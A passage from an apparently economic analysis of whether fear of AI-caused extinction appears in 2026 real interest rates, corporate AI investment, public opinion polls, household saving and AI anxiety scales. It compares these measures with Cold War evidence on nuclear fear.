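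Share prices show even less sign of fear. Neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia moved consistently around the releases. American shares did fall in February 2026, around the time a Citrini essay about AI destroying white-collar jobs went viral, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). If the essay caused the fall, investors were reacting to the threat of an economic disaster that they expected to survive.

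### Real rates in late 2026

Rates are higher now than when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument. The table combines the figures in their post with one Halperin gave in the Mercatus Center interview, the yield at an August bond auction from Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) and a December yield from EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

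| Date | 10-year real rate (%) | 30-year real rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | below −1 | below 0 |
| End of 2022 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 31 March 2026 | – | 2.75 |
| 20 August 2026 | – | 2.97 |
| 2 December 2026 | 2.91 | – |

The August auction produced the highest 30-year real yield in nearly 25 years. The ordinary 30-year yield later rose as high as 5.66% in October, then fell to 5.30% on 23 November, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). With expected inflation a little above 2%, the November figure implies a real rate of about 3%.

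The 30-year rate has risen from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to about 3%. If fear of annihilation explained the whole rise, it would imply a 1.4% chance of annihilation each year, or a one-in-three chance within thirty years. But there are more ordinary explanations. Tipswatch attributes the rise in real yields during 2026 mostly to an inflation shock. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) connects it to bond sales by governments and AI companies.

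Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had sold nearly $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, twice as much as in all of 2025, according to an article on the Chinese finance site 金融界, *AI基建债券“吸金黑洞”推升实际收益率* (2026). The American government's deficit for the year was expected to be much larger, at about $1.9 trillion. Investors had to fund both and could demand a higher return for doing so.

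If fear were driving interest rates up, households should mainly be saving less and consuming more. The clearest change is that companies are borrowing to build data centres, so borrowing is the better explanation. Fear could still be contributing, since belief in a 10% chance of annihilation over thirty years would account for only a quarter of the rise.

In March 2026, Halperin still thought markets were not predicting transformative AI with any confidence. He noted that a 30-year real rate of 2.75% was within the historical range, and that even growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates. The rate of about 3% in November is well below the 5.66% and 7.21% that Maresca's model produces without any contest for control of AI. So investors as a group probably don't share the forecasters' expectations, unless those models are badly wrong about how an AI boom would affect rates.

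Spending on AI suggests stronger expectations. Wachter and Wachter (2026), cited by Andrews and Farboodi, infer from technology companies' investment that the industry expects high economic growth, though with great uncertainty. These companies could be right about their profits even if the whole economy isn't transformed. Halperin suggests something like the boom of the late 1990s, in which AI companies grow fast but the economy's growth comes nowhere near 30%.

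### Why the builders invest more

A company that builds AI can believe that AI may kill everyone and still want to invest. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and will bring in $130 million after five years. The same money in safe bonds would grow to about $116 million. If there is a 20% chance that everyone dies first, the expected payout falls to $104 million for the data centre and $93 million for the bonds, so the data centre is still better. An equally likely nuclear war that destroyed the data centre but spared the bonds would make the bonds the better choice.

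A company that builds AI might make the danger worse, but it would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Its managers may also think that a rival will build the same thing if they don't. In a forum discussion of the model in his paper *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, Maresca quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as expecting overbuilding because "everybody's going to race". Maresca thinks companies are probably building because of both this race and the ordinary pursuit of profit.

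News of faster AI progress can increase both investment and fear, because the same advance could bring enormous profits or a catastrophe. In the Cold War, governments decided how many nuclear weapons to build and paid for them. Most firms had no part in making the weapons and could expect only losses if anyone used them. Arms makers could profit from the threat, and shares in steel and aircraft companies rose after Kennedy's address on Cuba, but these firms were not hoping for a breakthrough that would let them take over other people's work.

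For this reason, we can't tell from AI companies' spending whether their managers or shareholders are afraid. Firms that neither build AI nor supply the companies that do are more like the factory owners of the 1950s. But they also pay the higher interest rates that AI borrowing has helped cause, so if they cut back on buildings and other long-lived projects, it would be hard to tell whether fear was the reason.

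## What people who fear AI catastrophe say and do

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI could destroy humanity, but hardly anyone has studied whether people who fear this live differently. The few surveys that connect AI with saving or training are about job loss, and people who fear losing their jobs have different reasons to save than people who expect extinction. The evidence on how people who expect extinction behave is anecdotal.

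### What the polls asked

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that days later a safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Several pollsters then asked Americans what they thought.

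Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 22% saw a very small risk or none. These answers are hard to turn into probabilities, because someone can be almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity and still doubt that it will, and "moderate" might mean one chance in three or one in a hundred.

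In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. This is the highest figure, but it comes from the vaguest question. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting alone. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but harm can mean much less than extinction.

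In October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll taken more than seven months later, in which only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. If fear was growing, the second figure should have been higher. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because some people could take "destroy humanity" to include ruining civilisation but leaving survivors. Jain's figure is therefore the better measure of how many people expect extinction.

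YouGov has also asked repeatedly how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The figure had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How concerned are Americans about AI*, but it rose again after March 2025 (YouGov, 2025).

| Date | Respondents (US) | What they said | Share (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
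| April 2023 | 20,810 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46 | YouGov |
| Nov–Dec 2024 | 1,110 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36 | MarketingProfs |
| October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53 | SmarterArticles |
| May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27 | Jain |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63 | The Express Tribune |
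| September 2026 (published) | Adults | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73 | Quinnipiac University |

The latest rise in concern is almost entirely among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned grew from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups had heard about the same advances in AI. Some liberals may therefore be expressing distrust of AI companies, or of a president who dismisses the danger, rather than a new estimate of their chances of survival.

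Naming AI in the question may also affect the answers. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found earlier in 2026 that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. That is lower than the figure for the 2023 question about AI alone, even though "a technology" also covers nuclear weapons and engineered viruses.

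### Comparing the answers with Cold War polls

We can't compare these percentages directly with Gallup's on world war, because Gallup's questions set a date and none of the AI questions in the table does, as their publishers describe them. If "likely" means a 50% chance, it implies a yearly risk of 6.7% over ten years, 1.7% over forty years and 0.7% over a century.

In another way, the AI polls come closer to what the theory requires, because nobody survives extinction. The best Cold War match for Jain's 27% is therefore the 36% of high-school girls who in 1982 expected annihilation within their lifetime. The comparison is still loose, because the 1982 figure covers only teenagers and has a time limit. Quinnipiac's question about concern is more like the question about worry, to which 69% of the class of 1984 answered "sometimes" or "often", though a person can be concerned about something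 without thinking about it often.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a study of when the Swedish public expects AI to have various effects, found that about a third expected uncontrollable superintelligent machines. Expectations varied widely, and such machines would not necessarily kill anyone. Other polls ask what people expect under a particular condition. For example, the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Respondents who expect proper safeguards may not expect that harm.

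Economists would need a representative poll that asks for the probability of extinction within, say, ten and thirty years. The closest available poll is very unrepresentative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study at Harvard University, matched the answers that 89 people gave before and after a public lecture. Before the lecture, they put the risk at 50.5% on average. People who choose to attend such a lecture are probably more worried than other people. The attendees were also only moderately confident in their estimates, so some of the answers near 50% may have meant "I don't know", as such answers probably did in the nuclear polls.

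### Serious beliefs and low priorities

Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and about 2% thought extinction likely and did name it. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, hardly more than the 6% of voters overall.

The voters Jain's title describes as not caring might care but think that extinction is decades away, or that no politician can prevent it. They may also have agreed with the pollster about something they had never considered. When YouGov asked in 2023 about nine possible causes of the end of humanity, four concerned more people than AI did.

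Fear shows up more clearly in people's views about policy. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted developers to pause and 31% wanted them to continue. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% favoured independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But people who support a policy may not campaign for it, as with the nuclear freeze in the early 1980s.

People who fear AI may still use it. SmarterArticles contrasts the 53% who thought AI likely to destroy humanity with the 85% of chatbot users who found chatbots helpful, but a person can consistently hold both views. One person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful without making extinction any less likely.

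### Experiments with warnings

The best experiments on AI catastrophe forecasts measured opinions, not behaviour. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments in which 10,800 people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. According to the summary in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), the catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. People remained much more concerned about present harms whichever headlines they read.

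So a warning can change what people say, at least for a few minutes. The average estimate also rose after the Harvard lecture, from 50.5% to 56.9%, but there was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think the speaker wants. Neither study shows whether anyone was still more concerned a month later, and interest in nuclear war faded within weeks of *The Day After*.

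In theory, the date of a catastrophe matters as much as its probability. A person of forty who expects the end in 2030 has far more reason to stop saving than one who expects it in 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 experiment in which Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told randomly chosen groups that AI able to replace many workers would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the early dates were not significantly more alarmed than people given the late one. The experiment tested fear for jobs, but if people respond to forecasts of extinction in the same way, they may take in the warning and ignore the date.

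Campaigners also study these reactions. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health. The difficulty of connecting extinction with one's own life fits Fiske's finding that most people pictured nuclear war in abstract terms. A message that fails to bring people into a campaign might still affect their pension contributions, but the test did not cover this.

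No published experiment seems to have shown people a forecast of AI extinction and then measured their saving. In the closest experiment, Bennani, Berlin and Gandré (2026, *Extreme macroeconomic risk, personal expectations and financial decisions*) gave households in five European countries information about extreme economic risks. Changes in people's expectations of disaster seemed to affect the standard of living they expected for themselves. But small changes had no systematic effect on how they planned to save, invest or borrow.

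An experiment on AI could easily fail to find an effect for the same reason. If a forecast raised people's estimate of the chance of extinction within thirty years from 10% to 15%, then in Slemrod's two-period example they should cut their saving by 1.7% of first-period income with log utility, but by 0.3% with an elasticity of 0.2. If planned saving rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the experiment would need about 1,200 people in each group to detect the larger cut reliably, and more than 30,000 to detect the smaller one.

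### Saving against the loss of a job

A worker who expects AI to take his job expects a catastrophe he will survive, so he should save more now, while he still has a wage. Two studies tested this and found opposite results.

Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026), in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations*, studied the workers in a national survey of about 1,300 American household heads. The share who expected to save a smaller part of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% in December 2024 to 21% in December 2025. Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about eight percentage points more likely than other workers to expect this, after controlling for income, age and whether their saving had already fallen.

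The three economists suggest that some worried workers were already short of money or expected to be soon, and their data support this. Among workers who could afford less in 2025 than in 2024, 35% expected to save less, compared with 11% of those who could afford as much as before. When the economists controlled for this, the effect of job fears became smaller and less certain.

There are other reasons for caution. Only about 10% of people in the 2025 survey, at most about 130, feared for their own job. The gap between worried and unworried workers was about 15 points in 2024 but only about 5 in 2025. The survey also defined saving as income that people neither spend nor invest, so a worker who bought shares in AI companies instead of putting money in the bank would count as saving less, though he might be preparing for the future he feared.

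*Threats of AI?*, a study of workers in Luxembourg by Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, found that those who thought AI and other technology threatened their jobs or tasks paid more into voluntary pensions. The effect came mainly from people who usually work in less stable jobs. To test whether feeling threatened caused the extra saving, the study used instrumental variables, which requires a factor that makes workers feel more threatened but doesn't affect their saving in any other way. That condition is hard to prove, but the result is what the theory of precautionary saving predicts.

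The two findings may be compatible, since people can pay more into a pension and save less elsewhere. Neither is about extinction. The Luxembourg result even suggests that the workers expected to live, because a pension is one of the first things someone who expects annihilation should give up.

The people who fear extinction from AI are also partly different from those who fear losing their jobs to it. In the YouGov poll from late 2024, 36% of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, but 72% were not concerned about losing their own job or hours to it, so at least 8% were concerned about extinction but not about their own work. Asking people only whether they are "worried about AI" would group those who have a reason to save more, because they fear losing work, with those who have a reason to save less, because they fear extinction. The two effects on saving could then cancel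 out and go undetected.

Nobody seems to have compared fear of AI with saving, as Russett and Slemrod did for nuclear war, though it would not be difficult. The survey that Chapleau and colleagues used already covers saving and uses a rotating panel. Adding one question about the chance of extinction could show whether people who become more afraid then save less.

### Training and children

Fear of unemployment, unlike fear of annihilation, also gives people a reason to train for other work. The Smith School of Enterprise and the Environment's *Employees who fear technology-induced unemployment more likely to retrain* (2022) describes a survey of 18,000 workers in 16 countries, 30% of whom feared losing their job to technology. Those who felt more at risk were more willing to retrain. However, workers who say they are willing to retrain may not do it, and the survey predates ChatGPT, so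 respondents probably had robots and ordinary software in mind.

There seems to be no comparable survey on whether people who fear extinction study less, leave university or choose different careers. There also appears to be no representative survey comparing people's estimates of AI risk with the number of children they want, so nobody knows whether fear of AI is lowering birth rates.

### Believers who changed their plans

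The people in press and forum accounts are unusual, and many of them work on AI or know people who do. Tangermann, in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, repeats a report from *The Atlantic* that some researchers have stopped saving for retirement because they don't expect humanity to last that long. One is Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns of extinction from AI. Such cases show that some people do respond as the theory predicts, but not how common this is, because the press is unlikely to report on a researcher who fears AI and still pays into a pension.

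Others made smaller changes. In the forum discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you*, one person wrote that within a few months they had come to expect advanced AI about twenty years sooner. They compared this to a terminal diagnosis, sought counselling and took antidepressants, which helped. They were still saving for retirement, but they spent more freely, gave more parties and were moving into a career in AI. They directed all their donations to reducing the risk of extinction.

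That partial response is closer to what the theory predicts than giving up saving altogether. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1% a year. At that rate, money payable in thirty years would lose only 27% of its value to the saver. *Mourning a life without AI* says it is more likely than not that AI will kill everyone within twenty years. Even with a 50% chance of extinction over those twenty years, retirement money thirty years away would keep about a third of its value.

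The same writer no longer expects to raise a family in a world like today's. Extinction might end ordinary family life, but the writer also sees some chance that it would give way to a utopia with lifespans of billions of years. A survey that recorded only "AI has changed my plans for children" would not distinguish between these reasons.

Saving is also a poor test of whether someone believes their own forecast. The forum post *You can't really bet on doom* points out that many people save little anyway, so an empty pension account doesn't show that its owner expects catastrophe. It suggests that people who think humanity might still stop AI should spend their time and money trying to stop it, and that many prominent believers already do. Career changes may therefore be better evidence of their fear, though jobs in AI safety can also be interesting and well paid.

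### Measuring anxiety about AI

Psychologists usually measure anxiety about AI with the Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Scale, a questionnaire that hardly covers extinction. Wang and Wang published it in 2019. People rate its 21 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* gives examples from its four parts, which cover anxiety about learning to use AI, fear that it will replace someone's job, fear that people will become dependent on it, and fear of humanoid AI.

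The largest of these studies surveyed 3,270 German adults in January 2025, chosen to match the population by age, sex and state. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* reports an average score of 69.6 on a scale from 21 to 147, or 3.3 per statement, a little below the neutral answer of 4. Scores were highest among women, older people and people with little education. Retired people also scored high, although they have no job to lose, so the total measures more than fear of unemployment.

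A high score is a sign of worry, not illness. The German study provides averages for different groups for comparison, but a doctor can't use them to decide who needs treatment. The study also reports how scores correlated with symptoms of depression and anxiety. As in the NORC panel, the anxiety may have come before the worry.

Many studies give the scale to a single profession. *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals* combines results from health workers who took either the full questionnaire or a 16-statement version. In these studies, too, "AI anxiety" includes unease about new tools at work and fear of unemployment, so a nurse could score high without ever having thought about extinction.

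Psychiatrists define AI anxiety more broadly. The review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* describes it as fear, anxiety and stress that come from not understanding AI or not being able to control it, and includes worry about what AI means for human existence. It cites Johnson and Verdicchio's argument that misunderstanding adds to this anxiety, for instance when people forget the humans behind an apparently independent machine. Misunderstanding may contribute to some fears, but it doesn't explain fear of extinction well. In the late-2024 YouGov poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about it ending the human race, compared with 36% of all respondents. This suggests that teaching people more about AI would not necessarily calm them, although people often overrate their own knowledge.

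The warnings of September 2026 gave researchers a chance to repeat NORC's before-and-after comparison for AI, but no such study seems to have appeared yet. Researchers who already run panel surveys on sleep, mood and anxiety could still make the comparison if they add a question about extinction before the next warnings.
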